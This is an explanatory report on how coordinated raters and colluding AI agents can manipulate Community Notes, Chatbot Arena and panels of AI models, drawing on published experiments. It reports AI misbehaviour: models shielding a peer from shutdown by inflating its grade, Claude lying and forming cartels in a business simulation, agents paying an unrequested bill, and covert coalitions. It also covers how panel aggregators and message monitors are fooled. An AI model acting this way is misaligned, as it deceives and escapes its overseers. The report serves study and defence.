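| 10 Red, all helpful | 100% | 0.13 | No |
| 8 Red helpful, 2 Blue not helpful | 80% | 0.28 | No |
| 5 Red helpful, 2 Blue helpful, 3 Blue not helpful | 70% | 0.46 | Yes |
| 5 Red and 5 Blue, all helpful | 100% | 0.72 | Yes |

The first note fails because a shared viewpoint can fully explain its support, and 10,000 Red ratings would give it the same score. The third note passes despite a lower share of helpful ratings than the second, because some of its support comes from Blue. A coalition that recruits only from its own side therefore gains very little by growing, which is a large improvement on the 84% rule.

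The same feature makes notes easier to remove. If three more Blue raters mark the third note as not helpful, its score falls to 0.39 and the note disappears. A rule that requires agreement between camps gives each camp a near-veto, and the program calculates the same score whether Blue's raters are sincere, partisan or following instructions.

A coalition that wants to protect a false post often doesn't have to do anything, because a post stays unlabelled unless a note is approved. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Slow volunteers and honest disagreement could also produce that figure, so it is not evidence of manipulation.

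### A simulated campaign against helpful notes

On X, nobody knows for certain which notes deserve to appear, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the notes and raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters in the same pattern as X's real data. They assigned every note a true quality and a true viewpoint, then ran X's published program on the ratings and checked its decisions against those values.

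The program made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it withheld at least 30–40% of the helpful notes, and in some conditions more than 80%. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it withheld only about 1% of the helpful ones.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who behaved normally except that they marked down notes they judged good enough to publish. When these raters attacked helpful notes of every viewpoint, the system withheld every helpful note once they made up about 12% of all raters. The few notes it still published were all unhelpful.

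In another version, the bad raters attacked only helpful notes with one viewpoint, as partisans might do to protect their own side. When bad raters made up about 5% of all raters, the targeted notes began to do worse than the rest. At about 20%, the program withheld all the helpful targeted notes. The share of targeted notes it published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were almost unaffected. A much smaller group could be enough if the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. The share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the helpful targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%.

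X's program filters out unreliable raters by dropping anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter caught most of the indiscriminate bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they had shifted the final decisions toward their own ratings, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

The bad raters did their damage through false removal, by taking away good notes. They hardly changed the share of unhelpful notes that the program published.

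A coordinated group could bring down a note with far fewer than 20% of X's raters. X's data listed about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 20% would be 230,000 people. But the simulation scattered its bad raters at random over all the notes, whereas a real group can pick its targets. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 20% of those is about 18. A note that has only just collected ten ratings could fall to far fewer bad raters. On the other hand, the simulated raters all had a viewpoint that a single number could describe, and X has defences outside the parts of the program that Truong and colleagues studied.

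### Campaigns on the real platform

The news site Indicator found that just five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates, including the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on the 84 posts they were protecting, and often added their own notes saying no correction was needed. Notes on these posts disappeared more often than usual.

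Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. The effect is also hard to measure, because notes on political posts attract sincere opposition, and some of these notes would have disappeared anyway. The five accounts were sometimes right about the facts. The rating system is meant to remove mistaken notes, so only some of their successes would count as capture.

Another method is to ask followers for ratings. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes a channel called Shadow of Ezra with more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram. In March 2025 the channel asked subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as not helpful. X had begun displaying the note about three hours after the post appeared, and stopped about a day after the appeal. The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel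 and one other. They could not show that the subscribers caused the reversal. If one subscriber in 10,000 had responded, the note would have received 16 ratings from them.

### False approval and X's defences

False approval is harder to obtain under this system because the favourable ratings have to come from people who usually disagree. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coordinated group could fake that agreement. Using real data up to January 2025, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes (those with at least ten ratings and a score below the median) past the threshold.

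The result covers only the core formula. Selvam and colleagues list several other defences at X, including a program that looks for groups who regularly rate together, another that predicts whether a note's status will reverse, and a waiting period in which X gathers more ratings on a provisionally approved note. The estimate also leaves out the votes a note receives after it appears, when many more people see it and can vote it down. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and X has since changed its algorithm in response to the findings.

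Outsiders such as Truong and colleagues could test the system because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. The same data can help an attacker, but secrecy would at best slow down a determined group, and it would prevent outsiders from checking the platform's decisions.

### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, but people still rate them. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A model also judges whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later published a note for rating.

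After that, X bases the writer's daily quota on the share of the writer's notes that raters approved minus the share they rejected. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by a similar measure, so an AI writer needs a much better record than the typical volunteer to submit notes in large numbers. The quotas protect the raters' limited time, because without them one developer could overwhelm the volunteers with drafts.

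AI has become the main source of notes on X in less than a year. In an earlier count, CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, X's own AI writer alone produced 52% of the notes that raters approved. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs all six of the AI writers that dominate the programme.

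X's AI writers cannot rate anything, so they are not a coalition of voters, but they do affect what people vote on. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI. If X's model tends to miss a certain kind of misleading post, some of those posts will go uncorrected unless a volunteer or another developer notices. X also trained one of the writer's models on what contributors had previously found helpful, which teaches it to produce notes that raters approve, even though a persuasive note can be wrong.

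Human ratings are the main safeguard, and they work best when raters check notes independently. X's AI note writer uses versions of Grok, the AI model built into the platform, and users already ask Grok in public whether posts are true. If raters also asked Grok before judging a note, they could make the same mistake as the writer. How often this happens is unknown. The safeguard also depends on the rating accounts belonging to people, which identity checks would have to verify.

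### Votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena also relies on volunteers to rank AI models. Visitors to the website see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a leaderboard. A high position is valuable advertising, so developers have a motive to cheat.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested how many false votes it takes to change Chatbot Arena's ranking. The tests used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, so no false vote reached the real site. The most effective strategies raised a model's position with hundreds of false votes. In one demonstration, false votes raised a small Microsoft model 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one.

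Simpler cheating takes many more votes. Min and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which a coalition helped its favourite only when that model appeared. The coalition needed more than 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model by one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so only about 100 of every 10,000 votes count directly for the favourite.

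Both results fit the square-root rule for close elections fairly well. With 1.7 million votes and two models in each comparison, the average model had taken part in about 26,000 comparisons, and the square root of that is about 160. Neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are often nearly tied, so a coalition of about that size can be enough to swap them, though moving a mediocre model to the top would take a much larger one.

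When Min and colleagues ran their tests, the site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. Min and colleagues think a daily limit on votes from each internet address could stop a campaign that needs 10,000 votes. A campaign that needs only hundreds could more easily stay below such a limit by spreading its votes over many addresses or days. The researchers warned the site's operators in September 2024, and after testing several further defences they concluded that the site still needed stronger ones.

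### The swarm forecast

None of these cases required AI agents to run the accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that this will change. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, and adapt to the responses they get. A swarm also needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

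The prediction most relevant to ratings is that swarms will fake consensus. Accounts that seem to belong to different communities would express the same view and like one another's posts, and people would mistake this for broad agreement. Platforms detect coordination largely by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, so agents that vary their wording and timing would be harder to catch.

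Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and offer no measurements of AI-run accounts coordinating in this way. The past campaign they discuss in most detail is a large Twitter operation that a Russian organisation ran in 2016, mostly by hand. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the limits of human-run operations. That is plausible, but posts that are easier to produce will not necessarily reach or persuade more people.

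The Russian result is less reassuring about flags and ratings than about elections, because changing an election requires persuading large numbers of voters, while hiding a post or a note takes only a handful of ratings and no persuasion. The forecast here depends only on whether AI can run a modest number of accounts that pass as people, which is a much weaker assumption than mass persuasion.

There is still no evidence that anyone has used coordinated accounts to capture a rating system. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) talk with two researchers of influence operations about a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down. That is far more fake accounts than a flagging threshold of five or ten could withstand, but the takedown doesn't show that AI agents controlled the accounts or that the accounts rated anything. The best-measured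 AI accounts on such a platform are X's own note writers, which X labels as AI.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with outside audits. They admit that real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts and can look coordinated, so a detector will sometimes flag honest people. They also suggest giving users a tool that labels or hides posts from likely swarms and shares their feedback as an early warning. But a swarm could file false reports through that tool to get its opponents labelled as bots.

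## Can colluding agents swing a panel of AI models?

In a model panel, several AI models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, and an aggregator combines their answers into one decision. Developers use such panels to check facts and to judge which of two responses is better. A panel is much smaller than a rating system, which collects scores from thousands of accounts that rarely give reasons.

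The evidence on panels comes from laboratory experiments with language models. Researchers planted the adversaries and told them what to do, so the results show what a coalition could achieve but not how often one would form.

### How a panel reaches a decision

Each member first answers alone. In some panels the members then debate by reading each other's answers and reasons, and each may revise its own. The aggregator makes the final decision. It may pick the most common answer, or it may be another language model that reads the members' reasons and evidence.

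Suppose a company asks five models whether an invoice is genuine. Three say yes but give no reason that can be checked. Two say no because the supplier's bank details have changed. A majority vote would approve the invoice, but an aggregator that reads the reasons may well reject it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that debate and similar set-ups were, on average, about 4 percentage points less accurate than methods that sampled several answers without discussion or had a matched budget. In one of these studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five separate answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%.

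If every member has the same question and the same documents, messages between them cannot add information. They can only prompt more thinking, which may help or harm. Suppose that one round of debate corrects a share a of the members who are wrong and misleads a share b of those who are right. Accuracy then falls whenever it starts above

a / (a + b)

If a round of debate corrects 20% of the wrong members and misleads 5% of the right ones, the threshold is 80%, so debate would make a group that starts with 90% of its members right less accurate. An adversary tries to raise b, the share of right members who are misled. If it raises b to 20%, the threshold drops to 50%, and debate harms any group in which more than half the members start out right.

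### One adversary among three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which one adversary debated two honest agents for three rounds before the votes were counted. The adversary received a wrong answer to each question and tried to convince the others of it. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and the adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 points. Adding more agents or rounds did not remove this loss.

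Some of that damage requires no persuasion. If three honest agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. Replace one of them with an adversary, and both of the others must be right, which happens only 49% of the time. The group has lost 29 points before anyone has read an argument. (Copies of one model tend to be right together, so the loss in a real panel would be smaller.)

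The change between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion. In groups built on GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points during the debate as honest agents adopted the lone adversary's answer. With GPT-4o, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 9, and agreement with the adversary declined on all four sets of questions. Even in 2024, then, a lone adversary had little success in persuading the stronger model.

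### Three colluders among five

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested actual coalitions. The panel consisted of five GPT-4o agents that debated for one round. Another copy of GPT-4o acted as the aggregator and read their answers, reasons and evidence. Up to three of the five agents were adversaries. In one condition the adversaries all argued for the same wrong answer, and in another each chose its own. The table covers only the questions that the panel answered correctly without an attack, and shows how many of them it got wrong under attack.

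| Adversaries among five agents | Colluding on one wrong answer | Each choosing its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Three adversaries that each told different agents different things did worst, at 5.66%. Contradictory stories weaken support for any single wrong answer.

The test used 100 questions, and the percentages fit a panel that answered only 53 or 54 correctly without an attack. The three colluders therefore changed about 15 answers, and the three uncoordinated adversaries about six. This is reasonable evidence that coordination helps, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The top row is a reason for caution, because the two figures for a lone adversary differ by a factor of two even though it has nobody to collude with. That difference may be due to chance or to how the wrong answers were chosen.

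Under a simple majority vote, three colluders on a panel of five would always win. Here they lost on more than 70% of the questions because the aggregator took into account the evidence behind each answer.

The correct answer to one question, about which film had the highest worldwide box-office takings, was *Avatar*. When the three adversaries worked separately, they all ended the debate naming *Titanic*, but the aggregator still chose *Avatar*, reasoning that the case for *Titanic* relied on fabricated sources. When three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame* from the start, the aggregator accepted their answer, citing their agreement as the reason.

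At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the colluders succeeded mostly by swaying the aggregator. But the figure may understate their influence on the honest agents. In the *Endgame* case, both honest agents started with the correct answer, *Avatar*, and ended up calling the evidence inconclusive. They didn't adopt the false answer, but the aggregator was left with three confident reports and two doubtful ones. Running two or three rounds of debate instead of one changed the results very little.

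Newer models resisted much better. Three colluders turned 6.90% of the correct answers wrong in a panel built on GPT-5, and 3.28% in one built on GPT-6 Astra. The latter figure is consistent with two questions out of 61. Some of those changes may not be due to the attack, because 2–4% of the correct answers in the GPT-4o panel became wrong even when the adversaries pursued other goals, such as running up costs.

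The reason the newer panels did better is less clear, because Liu and colleagues changed the model in every role at once. GPT-6 Astra may be a better aggregator or an honest member that is harder to sway, but it may also be a weaker colluder that argues less forcefully for something it can identify as false. If weaker collusion is the main reason, a panel would be less safe when the colluding members run on a different model. Changing the model in one role at a time would show which role accounts for the improvement.

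### A compromised aggregator

When Liu and colleagues compromised the aggregator instead of the members, every answer that had been right became wrong. The aggregator could ignore the five reports and return any answer. An aggregator that weighs evidence protects a panel against a dishonest majority, but it moves the decision to a single model. DAOs face the same trade-off when they give a veto to a few guardians. A judgement about evidence is also much harder to audit than a vote count, which anyone can repeat. Publishing the members' answers alongside the decision would at least show when the aggregator had overruled them.

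Panels resisted false answers better than they resisted unwanted actions. When Liu and colleagues planted false documents in a question-answering task, the attack succeeded about three-quarters as often against a panel as against a single agent. In another test, the agents were asked only to update an address, but a file that the researchers had tampered with led them to an unrelated bill. Two of the five agents recommended paying it. After one round of debate all five did, and the aggregator sent the money. A single agent that read the same files updated the address and stopped. One likely reason is that the bill was real, so no evidence contradicted it, and the payment was wrong only because nobody had asked for it.

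Some researchers have designed aggregators that depend less on how many agents agree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes one that merges duplicate lines of reasoning and then examines the points where the remaining ones diverge. If three colluders repeated the same argument, it would count only once.

### Agreement without an aggregator

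Some groups of agents have no aggregator and must reach agreement among themselves. Small models are bad at this even without adversaries. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds and had to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries ended in valid agreement, with rates of 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16.

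Both models were small Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 15.8% of runs and the 14-billion-parameter model in 67.4%, so much larger current models might do far better. The larger model reached agreement 75.4% of the time when its instructions did not mention adversaries, but 59.1% when they warned that some might be present, although none were.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest agents. Even one adversary made agreement much rarer, although one in nine is well below the classical one-third limit. Most failed groups ran out of time, and very few settled on an invalid result.

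Adversaries may still be able to steer a group. The ones in this experiment were told to prevent agreement, so they succeeded if the group reached a stalemate, and they had no particular number to promote. The rules also made blocking easy, and blocking is all a coalition needs to do if it is happy with the status quo. A run ended only when two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, so with four adversaries among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

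Ordinary code can prevent some of these failures. Anand and Pappas restored agreement among small Llama agents by discarding the highest and lowest proposals. They also tested whether this filter has to be set to the exact number of adversaries, by having it drop six numbers from each end when the group contained none, two or four. The honest agents agreed in all ten trials each time, compared with six, three and two trials without the filter. Overestimating the number of adversaries therefore seems to be good enough, at least when they propose extreme values.

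Answers in words can't be ranked by size as numbers can, so Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ranked them by quality instead in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards a limited number of those that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

They compared this with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. Each group had seven agents, one of which lied and always reported complete confidence. When all the agents could communicate with one another, the strong honest agents' accuracy under the earlier method fell from 81% to 50% on maths problems and from 85% to 17% on commonsense questions. When agents did their own scoring, it fell only from 81% to 78% and from 83% to 82%. The commonsense test had only 30 questions. More importantly, the experiment tested a single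 liar rather than a coalition, and an agent's own scoring does not protect it from a falsehood it finds convincing.

### When most of the panel is corrupt

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no voting rule can recover the right answer from an honest minority if it uses only the final answers and treats all members and all answers alike. Suppose three of five members give the right answer and two colluders give the same wrong one. A useful rule must usually pick the answer with three votes. If one more member joins the colluders, the wrong answer has three votes and the right one has two. Because the rule treats all members and answers alike, it must now usually pick the wrong answer. To do better, it needs information besides the votes, such as the members' reasons.

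*The Consensus Trap* proposes that panel members write each answer together. They take turns adding short passages to a shared line of reasoning, so an honest member can insert a correction that the next member reads before continuing. The panel produces five such answers and votes on them.

The researchers tested this on five models and six sets of reasoning problems. When three or four of the five members were corrupt, joint writing was 25.1 points more accurate than ordinary voting on average, while ordinary debate was 4.0 points more accurate than voting. With one or two corrupt members, joint writing was almost exactly as accurate as voting on average, and debate was 5.2 points less accurate. Joint writing took about 10% longer than voting in a timing test.

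An honest minority can win this way if its passages repair more than the corrupt ones damage. In a smaller test with a Llama model, each honest passage raised the log-odds of the right answer over the planted one by 0.352 on average, and each corrupt passage lowered it by 0.047. With two honest and three corrupt members, a full cycle therefore added

2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.56

to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.75.

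The corrupt passages did so little harm partly because their writers were not determined colluders. In the main experiments, a corrupt member's instructions stated that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. Many members reasoned about the problem and rejected the claim. One panel still solved 80.5% of a set of logic problems when all five members were corrupt. A more direct order to choose the wrong answer led to a similar pattern of collapse and recovery, though the size of the effect depended on the model. Agents that adapt to what honest members write would be a harder test.

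Joint writing can also give a corrupt minority more influence than voting would, because everyone builds on the shared text, including its errors. When two of five members were corrupt, one Qwen model's accuracy on algebra problems was 81.2% with voting and 64.1% with joint writing.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In the earlier calculation, a correlation of just 0.1 between voters' errors made 100 votes equivalent to only about nine independent ones. Measured correlations between AI models are considerably higher.

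*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

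Newer studies express this as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judges, including several versions of the same models, that checked labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two responses, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events. The last column applies the earlier formula to each panel.

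| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built on five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

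The tasks differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Forecasting errors in particular tend to be correlated, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong at once. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat, but not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among the leading models, where the correlation was 0.40 within a company and 0.42 across companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the comparison covers only 46 questions.

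Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in one dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Over the whole dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its judges.

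A panel's owner who watches only for a rise in the average correlation between judges can miss collusion. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation across the whole panel can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. The owner would instead have to compare the judges pair by pair, on questions with known answers.

### When a mixed panel helps

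An honest panel is more accurate when its members make separate errors, but those errors can also give colluders more chances to swing the vote. Suppose a panel of five decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each honest member is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often the panel is wrong.

| Colluders among five members | Honest members err independently | Honest members always err together |
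|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 49% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Two colluders need only one of the three honest members to make a mistake. If the honest members err independently, at least one of them does so almost half the time. If they are identical copies, they vote together and lose only when all three are wrong. A varied panel therefore benefits more from an aggregator that examines reasons, which can stop one honest mistake from giving the colluders the decision. The copies' advantage in voting together is not a good reason to fill a panel with them, because they are easy to deceive all at once.

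A panel that includes much weaker models can be less accurate than a few strong models alone. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes instead of 1.9. On one benchmark, this raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On another, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the trio 68.0%. The benchmarks had 400 and 300 comparisons, so gaps of two or three points could be chance, but it makes sense that new members help if they are nearly as good as the old ones and make different mistakes.

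Studies of debate among mixed models found similar results. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed groups mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model groups. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7%, against 58.8% for Qwen models alone. Llama and Ministral were an exception, scoring 62.0% together but only 39.3% and 20.7% separately. The researchers ran each 100-question test only once, so this exception needs to be replicated.

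It may be best to mix small models and have them vote without debating. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports 19 combinations of team and knowledge task in which a mixed team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. Debate gave these teams no advantage over drawing more separate answers from the same models and counting votes.

An outside model can also be hostile. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested three Llama agents debating hard maths problems and found a final accuracy of 42%. Replacing one of them with an honest model from a different family raised the honest members' accuracy to 71%. When the replacement was adversarial, their accuracy fell to 22%.

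Whether to admit an outsider therefore depends on how likely it is to be hostile. Nilayam and colleagues base their break-even point on the share of changed answers that ended up wrong, which was 89% in the original panel, 35% with an honest outsider and 90% with a hostile one. By this measure, the outsider is worth admitting unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 98%. That threshold is far too high, because the original panel's revisions were already so bad that an adversary could hardly make the share worse. Final accuracy gives a more useful threshold. An honest outsider raises it by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, so the break-even chance of hostility is 29/49, or about 59%.

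An honest outside model can also help a panel that already contains an adversary. In a panel of three Llama agents, one of them hostile, at least one honest member abandoned its correct answer on 31% of the questions that both honest members had answered correctly at first. Replacing one honest Llama agent with the outside model cut this rate to 6%. In a similar panel built on GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4%. These figures count the outside model as an honest member, so some of the improvement may come from the outside model keeping its own correct answers more often, not from any effect on the other honest agent.

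## Have AI agents formed coalitions without being told to?

The adversaries in the panel experiments colluded because researchers told them to. Anyone deciding whether to let AI agents vote or review also needs to know how likely agents are to collude without being told to. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and two incidents in 2026, in which agents being tested took unauthorised action against real people and companies.

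How much a finding says about this depends on what people gave the agents beforehand.

| Type of evidence | What people supplied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed collusion | An order to collude | How much a coalition can achieve |
| Motive and means | A reason to favour certain agents and a way to do it, but no order | Whether agents take an opportunity to collude |
| Unprompted coordination | Neither an order nor an intended reason to work together | Whether coalitions form by themselves |
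| Similar behaviour | Only the same model or the same information | Whether agents can act as a bloc without a coalition |

### Orders and motives

The panel experiments are examples of instructed collusion. The language-model reviewers in assigned rings had a motive to mark down outsiders but were not told to, so they belong under motive and means. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) belongs in the same category. It reports that some models inflated a peer's grade when a low grade would have caused the peer to be shut down.

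Agents have also formed cartels when a task rewarded profit. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that after Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of a later model. Other things may also have changed between the models, but this is unusually direct evidence that training can create or remove a tendency to collude.

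### Collusion as a loss to the group

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without orders to collude. Each group of agents shared a task that a program could score, such as scheduling meetings, moving patients through hospitals or dividing up software work. In the software task, each agent chose one job. The group earned points for every job taken, with more for urgent ones, and lost points when an agent took unsuitable work or two agents chose the same job. The agents discussed their plans before acting.

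The main measure of collusion is the loss to this shared score, which Nakamura and colleagues call regret. If a group would normally earn 50 points and a coalition's choices reduce that to 42, the regret is 8. Agents rarely find the best plan even when they all cooperate, so the fair comparison is with the same group working normally.

A coalition can also gain points without reducing the total, which this measure would not detect. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculated how many more points each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If coalition members could each have earned one more point and the others four more, the coalition's advantage is three. A language model also read the agents' messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

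Nakamura and colleagues ran the most important test, which involved 19 models. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude or hinting that they should. They compared the results with runs on the same problems without the channel. In a third set of runs, they told the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

| Change from runs without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and order |
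|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is close to what chance would produce if the channel had no effect. Across all the models, the channel raised the advantage by an average of 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The rating of the agents' messages did rise reliably, by 0.51 on the five-point scale.

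Even that increase may not reflect collusion. Nakamura and colleagues present one private message as an example of unprompted collusion. In it, an agent says which job it is taking, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as the shared task required. The message is suspicious only because the other agents could not read it, which the researchers had arranged. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of simply having another way to communicate.

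One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain from the private channel. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 points over 50 runs, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But Nakamura and colleagues chose it for a longer test because it had shown a large effect in the first ten runs, and if those ten are among the 50, they inflate the result. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel than smaller ones, so the study gives little sign that this kind of collusion grows with ability.

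### Plans that came to nothing

Agents often planned to collude and then didn't, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". The paper compares talk with actions for each model, not for each plan, so it doesn't report what percentage of plans were carried out. Across the 19 models, those with larger increases in suspicious talk did not tend to produce larger gains for the coalition. The correlation was −0.24 when agents weren't ordered to collude and −0.14 when they were, and neither differs reliably from zero.

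One explanation is that the colluders never had a chance to carry out their plans. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, by letting the colluding agents choose before everyone else. The colluders still gained little, although better choices were available. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag many harmless plans. It could also miss agents that gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

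Nakamura and colleagues also varied the coalition's goal, its methods of persuasion and who could talk to whom. The members' roles mattered a great deal. In the hospital task, one agent, the supplier, controlled the supplies that the hospitals shared. Coalitions that included the supplier usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. The covert coalitions that included the supplier gained an advantage, but the group's total score stayed about as high as in honest runs.

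Persuasion helped some coalitions and backfired on others. When colluding agents falsely said that one participant was unavailable all week, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. The claim distorted the group's beliefs more than its schedule. Most of these comparisons used only five runs per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little.

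### Following the majority

Agents can end up voting as a bloc without any plan to do so. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; revised version published in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how groups of identical agents choose between two meaningless options. Each agent started with one of the options at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

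In groups of 50 agents, the stronger models (Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo) reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, within about ten choices per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

A single formula describes almost all the models. Let m be the lead of option A as a share of the group, so that m is 0.2 when 60 agents out of 100 favour A and 40 favour B. The probability that the next agent chooses A is

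P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

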